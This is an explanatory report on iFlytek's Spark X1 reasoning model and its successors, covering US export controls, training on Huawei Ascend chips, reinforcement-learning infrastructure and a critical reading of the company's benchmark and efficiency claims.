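# iFlytek Spark X1: a reasoning model trained on Huawei chips

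## iFlytek, Huawei and US export controls before Spark X1 (2019 to 2024)

Spark X1 (Xinghuo X1 in Chinese) is a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The Chinese speech and AI company iFlytek released it on 15 January 2025 and says it trained the model entirely on processors from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group. By then the United States had been restricting both companies' purchases for more than five years. Most published figures about the Spark models come from iFlytek, so the source of each figure matters.

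### The company and the Entity List

iFlytek has its headquarters in Hefei, in eastern China, and its shares trade in Shenzhen. It made its name in speech recognition and still sells translators, voice recorders and dictation software, but its largest line of business is schools. According to iFlytek's *2023 年年度报告* (2024), the annual report for 2023, education products and services brought in 28% of a revenue of 19.65 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). Hospitals, courts and local governments buy from it too. The state-owned phone operator China Mobile holds more than 5% of the shares and is also the biggest customer.

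On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to send controlled US technology to. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added 28 Chinese organisations in the rule *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019): 20 public security bodies in the Xinjiang region and eight companies. The Bureau tied all 28 to human rights abuses in a "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It described the companies as enabling that campaign but did not specify what each had done.

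Under the listing, anyone sending iFlytek an item covered by US export rules needed a licence, and the Bureau would presume against granting one for nearly all items. Huawei was already on the same list, according to Mondaq (2019), a legal news site.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the department moved from restricting particular buyers to restricting a class of chip for all of China. The new control covered processors that combined high arithmetic speed with data exchange with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, a threshold set out in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, met both criteria. Licence applications again faced a presumption of denial.

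The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also tightened the older restriction on iFlytek. For iFlytek and 27 other listed organisations, it extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods derived from certain American technology or software. iFlytek says it was put on the Entity List twice, and it is probably counting this rule as the second time.

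Nvidia legally avoided the chip control by selling China the A800, essentially an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Bureau came to believe that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. On 17 October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test and made total processing performance the main measure. This is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. One scoring between 1,600 and 4,800 needed a licence if its score was at least 5.92 per square millimetre. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold.

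Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, among others, and would take effect in 30 days. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that the government then told the company the rule applied immediately. Chinese firms could not avoid the rule by buying through foreign subsidiaries, because the licence requirement applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they did business. CSET expected these firms to use stockpiles and weaker chips, and to feel more pressure to find domestic alternatives.

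iFlytek had felt that pressure for longer than most. Its licence requirement covered everything subject to US export rules, so a chip that Nvidia had designed to slip under the general threshold was still not freely available to it. That may help to explain why a speech company committed itself to Huawei's hardware so early, ahead of much larger internet groups.

### Why training is harder to move than inference

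A language model goes through three stages. In pre-training, which usually takes the most computing power, it learns from very large amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Post-training shapes how it reasons and responds, partly through worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

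Inference is the easiest stage to move to an unfamiliar chip. A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, takes up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, so four chips with 64 GB of memory each can hold all of it. Another group of four can serve other users without exchanging data with the first, and if one group fails, the others keep running.

Pre-training the same model by the usual method takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must also store a correction for each parameter and running averages of past corrections. That comes to 1.6 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. To finish in months rather than years, engineers spread the work over thousands of chips, which must pool their corrections at every step before any can continue, so one slow link delays them all. Rounding errors that would be harmless in a single answer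 can build up over weeks and destabilize the run. Training also requires more software, because it needs fast routines for computing the corrections as well as for running the model. Reinforcement learning involves both running and training the model, which generates attempts and is then updated based on them.

Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's founder and chairman, said at a business forum in August 2023 that basically all training of large models had until then been done on Nvidia chips, and that his side could manage only minor tuning. He said the work with Huawei had "basically solved this problem" (Li, 2023, *iFlytek founder Liu Qingfeng*). It was early to declare success, since the two companies had yet to open their training cluster and the first model from it was five months away.

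### The Ascend 910B

The chip was Huawei's Ascend 910B, which the Chinese foundry SMIC appears to manufacture. CSET traced its first appearance in technical documents to October 2022 and thinks Huawei probably didn't market it before early 2023. The fastest of at least four versions has a peak speed of 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second (400 TFLOPS), and the slowest reaches 280. The available figure for the links between chips is less reliable because it comes from EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, an online database that mostly repeats vendors' own claims and lists 32 processing cores for the chip, whereas CSET found 20 to 25 active ones.

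| | Ascend 910B (best version) | Nvidia A100 (80 GB version) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 400 TFLOPS (CSET) | 312 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 64 GB (CSET) | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,600 GB/s (CSET) | about 2,000 GB/s |
| Links to other chips in the same server | 392 GB/s (EvoKernel) | 600 GB/s |

The 910B has faster peak arithmetic but moves data more slowly, with links about as fast as those of the slowed-down A800. A chip reaches its peak arithmetic speed only when data arrive without delay, which often doesn't happen in training. CSET makes a similar point about the original Ascend 910 of 2019, which also matched the A100 on paper but fell short of it in practice.

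Software was the other gap. Most training code is written for CUDA, the programming platform Nvidia has developed since 2007. Huawei offers an equivalent, CANN, and its own framework, MindSpore. But each basic operation in a model (an "operator", such as multiplying two matrices) needs a fast routine written for the particular chip. EvoKernel lists an official Huawei engine for inference and community support for two open-source ones, but no support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which save memory and time on newer Nvidia chips. For training, the best indication of the effort is iFlytek's annual report, which describes a joint team of several hundred people from the two companies working on the operator libraries.

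Huawei's headline figures put the 910B 25% ahead of the original 910, at 400 TFLOPS against 320. CSET took that gain apart. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it performs per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second. Working from technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products that use them, CSET arrived at 8,704 operations per cycle for each 910B core, so that:

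peak TFLOPS = 8,704 × active cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

Twenty cores at 1.8 GHz give 313 TFLOPS, the rating of Huawei's 910B3 version. CSET trusted this formula for performance enough to conclude that one clock speed in Huawei's documents was a mistake.

CSET attributed 40 of the 80 TFLOPS gained between the two generations to a faster clock and 20 to a second vector unit in each core. (A vector unit applies one operation to many numbers at once, such as adding two lists together, while the matrix unit does the heavy multiplication.) The last 20 came from a change in how Huawei rated its chips, because it counted only the matrix units in the old chip but both matrix and vector units in the new one. The old chip rates 340 TFLOPS under the new method, so the real gain is 60 TFLOPS, or 18%.

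In Huawei's favor, CSET's own notes suggest that machine-learning software could not use the old chip's vector units but can use those on the 910B. Customers training models therefore gained the use of these units, even if the old chip already had them. The larger problem for Huawei was that Nvidia now had a faster chip, the H100, with a peak of 989.5 TFLOPS, so a chip that matched the A100 only matched Nvidia's best from 2020.

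### Feixing No. 1 and Spark V3.5

iFlytek told investors on 19 October 2023 that it was using the 910B and considered it equal to the A100. Li (2023), in *Chinese AI tech giant iFlytek said Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches...*, dated the two companies' cooperation on AI to early that year. There is some outside support for the first half of this, since CSET names iFlytek among the chip's buyers. In September the partners had also started a joint project on data-centre networks for large models, which Huawei (2023) announced at its annual conference. That was a sensible place to put effort, given how much a training run depends on the connections between chips.

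On 24 October, iFlytek and Huawei opened Feixing No. 1 ("Flying Star"), a cluster of ten thousand processors that iFlytek said could support the training of models with a trillion parameters. The new US rule had come out a week earlier, but work on the cluster had been going on for months, so it cannot have been a response to that rule in particular.

The first model to come out of the cluster was Spark V3.5, released on 30 January 2024, which iFlytek loosely described as having hundreds of billions of parameters. Gong (2024), in *iFlytek's upgraded AI model 'better than GPT-4 Turbo' in 3 areas*, reported for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that training had taken more than 90 days. The model was released 98 days after the cluster opened, so training either began almost immediately or was already under way before the opening ceremony.

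iFlytek's press release called V3.5 the "first foundation model that was trained by a domestic computing power platform", in TechNode's translation. In its annual report three months later the company claimed less: the first such model open to the general public. The narrower wording is the safer one, because Huawei had been training its own PanGu language models on Ascend chips since 2021. Caixin Global's *Daily Tech Roundup* (2024) reported that iFlytek had used Ascend chips exclusively. No outsider is known to have inspected the run, but the company repeated the claim in a securities filing for whose accuracy its directors accept legal liability, and that gives it more weight than a launch event would.

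iFlytek's claims about quality are less well supported. The company said that V3.5 beat GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in language understanding, mathematics and voice interaction. It also said that V3.5 reached 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's level in coding and 91% of the level of GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, in handling several kinds of input. TechNode pointed out that iFlytek had not specified its judging criteria, and without the test questions and scoring method, these percentages can't be interpreted. Accounts of the multimodal results also conflict. The annual report put V3.5 behind, while Live Science's *New Chinese AI model 'better than industry leader' in key metrics* (2024) reported Liu's claim that it was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. iFlytek was more specific about speech, its old speciality, where it claimed better recognition than OpenAI's Whisper V3 in 37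 languages, but this result also came from its own testing.

iFlytek's profit before one-off items fell by 72% in 2023, to 118 million yuan. The company blamed spending on domestic replacements for foreign technology and model research on its domestic platform. Net profit still rose by 17%, helped by 404 million yuan in government grants and 230 million yuan in gains on financial assets.

iFlytek released Spark 4.0 on 27 June 2024. According to TechNode's *iFlytek chairman touts latest AI Spark 4.0 model* (2024), the company again said it had trained the model only on the platform it shared with Huawei, and this time it claimed a lead over GPT-4 Turbo in five areas but conceded that it lagged in coding and multimodal work. By that account, Liu had kept his promise to reach GPT-4's level by the middle of the year. OpenAI had released the newer GPT-4o six weeks earlier. In September OpenAI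 previewed o1, its first reasoning model, and iFlytek released Spark X1 four months later.

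## Spark X1 from January to July 2025: its training and the comparison with o1 and R1

### The launch of 15 January

iFlytek launched X1 with a mathematics demonstration. Its researchers gave the model questions from China's university entrance exam (the gaokao), school olympiad problems and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students, and X1 worked through them step by step. The company ranked X1 first in China for mathematics in Chinese. ijiwei, a Chinese technology news site, listed the tests X1 had taken: school and university mathematics, both with competition problems, plus AIME and MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. iFlytek's researchers also said X1 had beaten o1 on some of them, according to Liu Jiaxin, in *China releases Spark X1 deep reasoning model that packs a math computation punch*. Neither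 report includes a score, and iFlytek apparently ran the tests itself, so outsiders had nothing to check.

On 20 January the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights (parameters) anyone could download. From then on, iFlytek compared X1 with both o1 and R1.

### Why reinforcement learning strains a cluster

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a cluster alternates between generating long answers and updating the model's weights. Each new round of answers should come from the latest weights or slightly older ones, so the two kinds of work can't simply run on separate machines at their own pace.

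Huawei's Pangu Team, in *Pangu Embedded* (2025), described such a system for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the system compares each answer's reward with those of the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the computation used to generate them does not improve the model.

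iFlytek has described its own scoring only in outline. In January it spoke of feedback on whether an answer was correct. In slides for investors that August, iFlytek (2025) mentioned a critique model and fine-grained feedback, which presumably means judging parts of an answer as well as the result.

Writing the answers is slow because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must read the weights from memory for each one. Memory speed tends to matter more here than arithmetic, and the 910B has weaker memory than Nvidia's A100. Answers in Huawei's system ran from 10,000 to more than 32,000 tokens, so chips that finish early can sit idle until the longest answers are done. Updating the weights depends more on arithmetic and on the links between chips, so it needs a different layout. Huawei's team spread each copy of the model over 64 chips for updating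 and 8 for writing answers. The same 1,024 chips therefore held 16 copies during updating and 128 during writing, and the system had to rearrange the weights when it switched between the two.

iFlytek said at the launch that it had solved three problems with Huawei: the tight coupling of training and inference, high-throughput generation, and the optimization of operators for Chinese chips. It gave little detail, but Huawei's paper is a guide to what the solutions probably involve.

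Huawei's team found that using one set of chips for both writing responses and updating the model achieved up to twice the throughput of using two separate sets. The team also let the stages of the process run up to four steps apart, so that fast stages did not have to wait for slow ones. Idle time fell by about 30%, and rewards changed by less than 1%.

During generation, a central queue sends new requests to free chips, and the system splits long sequences into chunks that suit the chip's memory. Together, these two methods roughly halved the delays from long answers.

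Optimizing operators is slower and more laborious. One common method is fusion, which merges several operations into one routine to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. In the slides for its April earnings call, *2024年年度暨2025年第一季度业绩说明会* (2025), iFlytek said it had optimized more than 150 operators and solved over 500 basic hardware and software problems on the Feixing No. 1 cluster during 2024.

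### The March and April upgrades

iFlytek upgraded X1 on 3 March and gave its size as 70 billion parameters, against 671 billion for R1. The available account is a thin one, by datayuan, in *Iflytek completed the X1 upgrade of Spark deep inference large model*. By that account iFlytek claimed parity with R1 and o1 in mathematics and a lead over them in Chinese mathematics, again without scores. It also released a medical version of X1.

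The smaller size makes X1 cheaper to install. According to iFlytek's *科大讯飞股份有限公司投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), the written record of the April call, X1 runs on four 910B chips, an eighth of what R1 needs. The models' sizes support this claim. At two bytes per parameter, X1 takes up 140 GB, which fits in the 256 GB of four chips, while R1 takes up 1,342 GB and needs at least 21 chips, not counting working memory.

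X1's smaller size reduces the memory it needs, but not the arithmetic. R1 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, in this case 37 billion. X1 is dense, so every token passes through all 70 billion, and it does nearly twice as much arithmetic per token as R1. iFlytek's description of X1 as an order of magnitude smaller therefore makes it sound more efficient than it is.

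The next version carried the date 20 April. iFlytek announced it on WeChat the following day, shortly after Washington restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, as The Star's *No need for Nvidia* reported. This time the company claimed more than mathematics. Ma (2025), in *iFlytek claims its latest LLM rivals OpenAI and DeepSeek*, listed improvements in coding, logical reasoning, text generation, language understanding and factual questions too, and attributed to iFlytek the claim that X1 now rivalled o1 and R1. The April slides contain the scores, all in per cent:

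| Test | X1 (20 April) | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 79.5 |
| MATH-500 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 82.7 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| AGI-Eval (exam questions) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| HumanEval-X (coding) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| iFlytek's own: mathematics | 89.7 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| iFlytek's own: coding | 80.7 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| iFlytek's own: logical reasoning | 81.2 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
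| iFlytek's own: text generation | 87.5 | 87.8 | 84.7 |
| iFlytek's own: language understanding | 86.9 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| iFlytek's own: factual questions | 86.5 | 85.7 | 86.1 |

X1 scores higher than o1 on nine of the twelve tests and higher than R1 on five. Apart from AIME, no gap between X1 and R1 exceeds 1.3 points. The AIME gaps look larger only because the contest has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. X1 leads R1 by one problem on the 2025 contest and trails it by slightly less than one on the 2024 contest. On MATH-500, X1 leads R1 by two problems out of 500, and all three models are so close to full marks that the test hardly separates them.

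The table's R1 scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 match those DeepSeek published, so iFlytek may have copied them instead of running R1 under the same conditions as X1. When iFlytek reprinted the table in August, it left out AIME 2024, where X1 had trailed R1 by the most.

Half of the tests are iFlytek's own, and it drew their questions mainly from real requests, including those that users sent to its Spark app and programming interface. This is a sensible way to check whether a product serves its customers, but it favors a model whose developer has spent years tuning for those customers. The comparisons for specialist work are even more lopsided. On nine legal tasks, iFlytek reported 82.9% for a model it had adapted to legal work and 59.1% for R1, a general model.

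Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well, because a program can check a final answer easily and reliably. A model can therefore improve a great deal at mathematics without improving as much at tasks that are harder to score. The April table is decent evidence that X1 was close to R1 on mathematics problems with short answers, but weaker evidence that it matched R1 overall.

### From 20% to nearly 80% of Nvidia's efficiency

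Liu Qingfeng told investors that at the end of 2024 the Ascend 910B reached only 20% of Nvidia's efficiency in training reasoning models, and that the figure had since risen to nearly 80%. Trivium China's *iFlyTek announces reasoning model trained entirely on domestic chips* (2025) says he made the remark on the 22 April earnings call. tech360.tv's *iFlytek Showcases AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips Amid US Tech* (2025) repeated it from the South China Morning Post without naming the Nvidia chip.

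iFlytek's written record of the call has different numbers, both measured against the A100. One is a rise from 55% to 85% through adapting and optimizing the 910B. The other, from 30–50% to 85–95%, covers general models and o1-style reasoning models together.

Later statements suggest that the comparison was with the A800. Jiang, in *Tech war*, reported Liu's figures as 25% of an A800 at the end of 2024 and 73% since, and the August slides give the same figures for training reasoning models. A year after the first call, iFlytek's *2025年年度暨2026年第一季度业绩说明会* (2026) gave the efficiency of reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as 30% of an A800's in December 2024 and 84% in June 2025. iFlytek (2026) told investors that the comparison was with an A800 cluster of the same size, and that 30% was the efficiency before any tuning. So Liu most likely meant reinforcement learning for reasoning,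 measured against the A800, which is an easier standard than the A100 because the A800 has slower links.

With the same number of chips, the time a job takes on Huawei hardware is its time on Nvidia hardware divided by the relative efficiency. A job that takes 30 days on Nvidia chips takes 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 days on Huawei chips at 20% efficiency and 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 days at 80%.

| Source | Nvidia chip | Efficiency | Length of a 30-day Nvidia job |
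|---|---|---|---|
| tech360.tv, April 2025 | Not named | 20% to nearly 80% | 150 to 37.5 days |
| iFlytek, April 2025 | A100 | 55% to 85% | 55 to 35 days |
| iFlytek, August 2025 | A800 | 25% to 73% | 120 to 41 days |
| iFlytek, April 2026 | A800 | 30% to 84% | 100 to 36 days |

These figures can't all measure the same thing, or efficiency would have fallen between April and August. But the figures for reasoning models all show efficiency rising from between a fifth and a third to about three-quarters or more.

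The two companies began developing X1 in June 2024, according to tech360.tv. If efficiency was still 20–30% of Nvidia's at the end of that year, most of the reinforcement learning for the January version took three to five times as much chip time as it would have on Nvidia hardware. In April, iFlytek acknowledged that adapting to the 910B had put its models two to three months behind the industry's best.

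Earlier claims show that a percentage means little unless the chip and the task are specified. In August 2023 Liu called Huawei's chip the equal of the A100, as Li reported. In June 2024 the Huawei executive Wang Tao put the 910B at up to 80% of the A100's efficiency in training large language models, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Self-developed AI Chip Challenges NVIDIA, Boasting Its Ascend 910B to Be* (2024). Neither claim strictly contradicts the 20%, because training a reasoning model was a newer and more difficult task. But a customer who had heard only the earlier figures would have expected much better performance.

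### Huawei's own training runs

Huawei has published more about training on Ascend chips than iFlytek has. Huawei's Pangu Team, in *Pangu Ultra* (2025), described training a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 chips. The team reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of over 52%. MFU is the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that a training run puts to use, and for a dense model it is roughly:

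MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second)

The 6 is a standard estimate of training operations per parameter per token. Pangu Ultra's pre-training on 13.2 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. Huawei's team did not specify which version of the chip it used. At 313 trillion operations a second, iFlytek's figure for the 910B, the run would take about 93 days at 52% of that speed, or 112 days at the 43% the team had reached before its last round of improvements.

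By then, Huawei's team had already reduced the time chips spent idle by changing the schedule. The team had divided the model into eight stages on different chips, like an assembly line, and each batch passed through in 16 slices. Some chips are idle while the line fills and empties, which wastes 7 of every 23 time slots, or 30%. The team then gave each chip six small pieces of the model instead of one large piece, which cut the waste to 7 of every 103 slots, or 6.8%, on the same hardware.

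MFU compares a chip with its own peak, whereas iFlytek's figure compares it with another company's chip on the same job:

relative efficiency = (Huawei MFU × Huawei peak) ÷ (Nvidia MFU × Nvidia peak)

iFlytek lists peaks of 313 trillion operations a second for the 910B and 312 trillion for the A800, so the peaks practically cancel out. A relative efficiency of 80% could then mean 40% MFU against 50%, or 12% against 15%. Low values on both sides are quite likely in reinforcement learning, where writing the answers leaves much of the arithmetic capacity unused. Pangu Ultra's 52% is good evidence that a big Ascend cluster can handle pre-training, but it can't confirm Liu's 80%.

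*Pangu Embedded* is more relevant. Going from 20% to 80% requires a fourfold gain. Sharing the chips between writing and updating at most doubled throughput. If the chips had been idle half the time, cutting that idle time by 30% would add another factor of 1.3, for a total of 2.6. Better operators would have to supply the rest. This is only a rough check, since the gains may overlap and the model was a tenth of X1's size. Huawei's team did not compare its system with Nvidia chips either. iFlytek's own chart also shows a series of separate gains, nine between 30% and 84%, the largest from 52% to 64%. A fourfold improvement from such a poor start is believable, though nobody outside the two companies has confirmed it.

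Pangu Ultra also makes X1's test scores less surprising. Huawei's team reported that the model scored 80.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.4% on MATH-500, slightly better than R1 on both. But training on Chinese chips was still not routine a year later. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) treated the refinement of a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips as news and described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

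### The July version and the outside tests

In July iFlytek released another upgrade, Spark-X1-0720, and compared it with newer models. A broker's note, *星火大模型持续升级，AI 赋能多领域应用突破* (2025), put it level with OpenAI's o3 and with R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update of R1. iFlytek (2025) said X1 now handled more than 130 languages and hallucinated less, making fewer false statements and keeping closer to the documents it was given. Liu Cong, who heads the company's research institute, said it surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in languages including Arabic, German and Japanese, China Daily reported. GPT-4.1 is an easier comparison than o3 because it does not reason at length before answering. China Innovation Watch's *iFlytek’s AI tutor doubled revenue in six months* (2025) gave a hallucination rate of 2.39%, against 6.8% for comparable systems, on internal tests.

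Researchers could test R1 on their own machines because DeepSeek had released the weights. iFlytek kept X1 closed and told investors in April that open models were not reliable enough for important industries. It does not appear to have published a technical report on X1. But in October 2026 it open-sourced a successor, Spark-X2.6, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026).

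The University of Hong Kong's business school ranked 36 Chinese and American models on reasoning in Chinese in *港大經管學院發佈中文語境下AI「最強大腦」評測*, published in August 2025. The researchers wrote or heavily adapted 90% of the questions, which makes it harder for a model to benefit from having seen them before. They did not test X1, so the ranking can't show how it compares with the other models. (The "X1-Turbo" in the ranking is a Baidu model.) iFlytek's only entry was Spark 4.0 Ultra, a general model without X1's reasoning training, which came joint 28th with 77.5 points. R1 came joint 5th with 89.5.

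Chinese media tested Spark on gaokao questions in 2025, and iFlytek's April 2026 slides include three of the results: 141 out of 150 in mathematics from the technology site IT之家 (IT Home), 53 out of 60 for a Chinese essay and 19.5 out of 20 for an English one. Other people ran these tests, but iFlytek selected the scores for a results presentation to investors and left out the rival models' marks and the version of Spark tested.

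*中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Hong Kong, again left out X1, but it helps in judging how significant it is to match R1. Three people from olympiad training squads, including an international silver medallist, marked the models' full solutions to olympiad problems for correctness, logic and originality. R1, which scored 97.3% on MATH-500, received 20 and came joint 17th of 37. Spark 4.0 Ultra received 12, and the top model, OpenAI's GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, received 48.

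## Spark X1.5 and its successors, November 2025 to October 2026

iFlytek released Spark X1.5 on 6 November 2025 with a new design. Where X1 was dense, X1.5 is a mixture of experts (MoE) with 293 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, according to Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* (2025). It does less than half of X1's arithmetic per token but stores four times as many parameters.

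Pandaily also reported that X1.5 runs on a single Ascend server. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 586 GB, more than the 512 GB of memory in a server with eight 910B chips. Presumably iFlytek either stores each parameter in one byte, which would reduce this to 293 GB, or uses a server with the newer 910C, which has more memory.

### Why a mixture of experts strains the links between chips

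Most layers of an MoE model contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Training X1.5 by the usual method takes about 4.7 terabytes of memory, so engineers have to spread the experts over many chips. At each of these layers, a token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back before the next layer can start. The same traffic runs in reverse when the system computes corrections. The design reduces arithmetic but adds communication, so it is poorly suited to a chip whose weak point is its links to other chips.

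Huawei's Pangu Team noted in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that Ascend chips have a lot of computing power relative to their communication and memory bandwidth. The team trained a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model's router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert handles every token.

The team raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on 6,000. Total throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second. Throughput per chip rose by a factor of 1.6, consistent with an equal rise in MFU.

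One improvement reduced traffic between servers, where links are much slower than inside a server. The usual method sends a separate copy of a token to each of its eight experts, wherever they are. Huawei's team instead copied each token once to each of the other three servers in its group, then passed it to the experts over the fast internal links. By the paper's formulas, this cuts traffic between servers from eight units per token to three. The team also scheduled transfers to run while the chips were computing.

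Uneven demand for experts was another problem, because all the other chips must wait for a chip with popular experts. Engineers can cap the number of tokens each expert accepts and skip the rest. With such a cap, the 718-billion-parameter model skipped about 8% of its tokens, and in tests on a smaller model, skipping tokens made it learn less well. Huawei's team instead kept every token and moved experts between chips as demand shifted.

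Even after all this, 30% is well below the 52% that Huawei reported for its dense Pangu Ultra. The Chinese chip designer Moore Threads reported a similar gap for its own cluster, 60% for dense models and 40% for MoE, according to the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu). MoE can still save chip time. If iFlytek's chips ran at Huawei's two rates, training X1.5 would take about a quarter less chip time per token than training X1.

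### The claims for X1.5

iFlytek said it had solved the efficiency problem for MoE training on Chinese hardware. taibo.cn's *iFlytek releases Spark X1.5 deep reasoning model* (2025) gave the figure as more than 93% of the efficiency of international competitors. In KrASIA's *iFlytek unveils Spark X1.5 model*, the same number became 93% of "international benchmark performance", which sounds like a test score. The first version is more likely to be right, since iFlytek had been publishing training efficiency relative to Nvidia chips all year.

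At 93% of the speed of Nvidia chips, Huawei's chips take about 32 days to finish a job that takes 30 on Nvidia's. Neither report names the Nvidia chip or the model used for the comparison.

Pandaily reported another efficiency figure, a rise in X1.5's "reasoning efficiency" from 25% to 84%. This is probably a mistranslation, because both numbers match iFlytek's figures for its efficiency in *training* reasoning models, at the end of 2024 and in June 2025. Pandaily credited its story to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and a translator could easily have dropped the word for training. If so, the figure comes from work on X1 and doesn't measure how well X1.5 reasons.

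iFlytek said X1.5's overall performance across more than 130 languages was over 95% of that of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but the reports name no test. Pandaily said X1.5 ranked first on AIME 2025, the mathematics contest on which X1 had scored 73.3% in April, but gave no score. By November the best models were solving nearly all of the problems, so a single problem could decide first place.

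### X2, X2.5 and X2.6

X2 followed in February 2026 and X2.5 on 7 September. *讯飞星火X2.5发布，重点提升代码与智能体能力* (赵, 2026), published in China Science Daily, reports that iFlytek aimed X2.5 at coding and at agents, programs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. X2.6 came out on 22 October, 45 days after X2.5. Both have the same 293 billion total and 30 billion active parameters as X1.5. The main visible change in X2.6 is its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which grew to a million tokens. The tracking site LLM Reference lists 256,000 for X2.5 (*Spark X2.5 293B*, 2026).

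Long contexts take a lot of computation to serve. A server can reduce this by keeping the intermediate results for text it has already processed and reusing them when the same text comes up again. According to 华龙网's *从科大讯飞“1024”开发者节 看全国产AI的技术跃迁和落地实践* (2026), iFlytek raised the share it could reuse from 63% to 95.7% and reported a 4.5-fold overall gain in inference efficiency.

iFlytek most likely kept the large version of X2.6 closed, though some coverage suggests that outsiders can download it. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026), which People's Daily Online republished, said iFlytek had "released and open-sourced" X2.6 and then described the 293-billion-parameter version. But 吕 (2026), in *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6，端侧4B小模型本地处理敏感信息*, mentioned open access only for a 4-billion-parameter version and listed prices for using the large one through iFlytek's servers. In late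 November, the repository page for *Spark-X2.5* (2026) by SparkLLM, the iFlytek subsidiary that publishes the open models, displayed the small X2.6 and no large model. The page shows only a selection of SparkLLM's projects, so this isn't proof.

### The small open models

The subsidiary had released its first open models, X2.5-4B and X2.5-1.7B, on 1 September. They have about 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a robot, and anyone may use and modify them under the Apache 2.0 licence. Outsiders could now test a Spark model on their own machines, which they could never do with X1.

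XHToken's *Spark-X2.5* model card (XHToken is SparkLLM's account name) says the company trained both models on Huawei Ascend clusters. Pre-training used about 20 trillion tokens, and a further stage of hundreds of billions of tokens trained the models to handle inputs of up to a million tokens. The company then trained on worked examples, used reinforcement learning to produce several specialist models in areas such as coding and reasoning, and trained a single model to combine their strengths.

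The card compares the models with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. These are some of its scores, in per cent; a dagger marks those taken from the rivals' own publications:

| Test | X2.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-E4B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 90.7 | 83.0 | 88.2 | 42.5† | 82.1† |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.4 | 67.2 | 77.2 | 54.5 | 72.8 |
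| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 41.6 | 38.8† | 53.1† | 14.0† | 44.2† |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder fixes) | 44.4 | 29.4† | 33.8† | 4.0† | 21.9† |
| BFCL-V4 (using tools) | 65.1 | 50.3† | 66.1† | 36.9 | 37.4 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 75.1 | 79.9† | 79.1† | 42.2† | 69.0† |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 56.3 | 57.0† | 63.0† | 34.7 | 55.3† |
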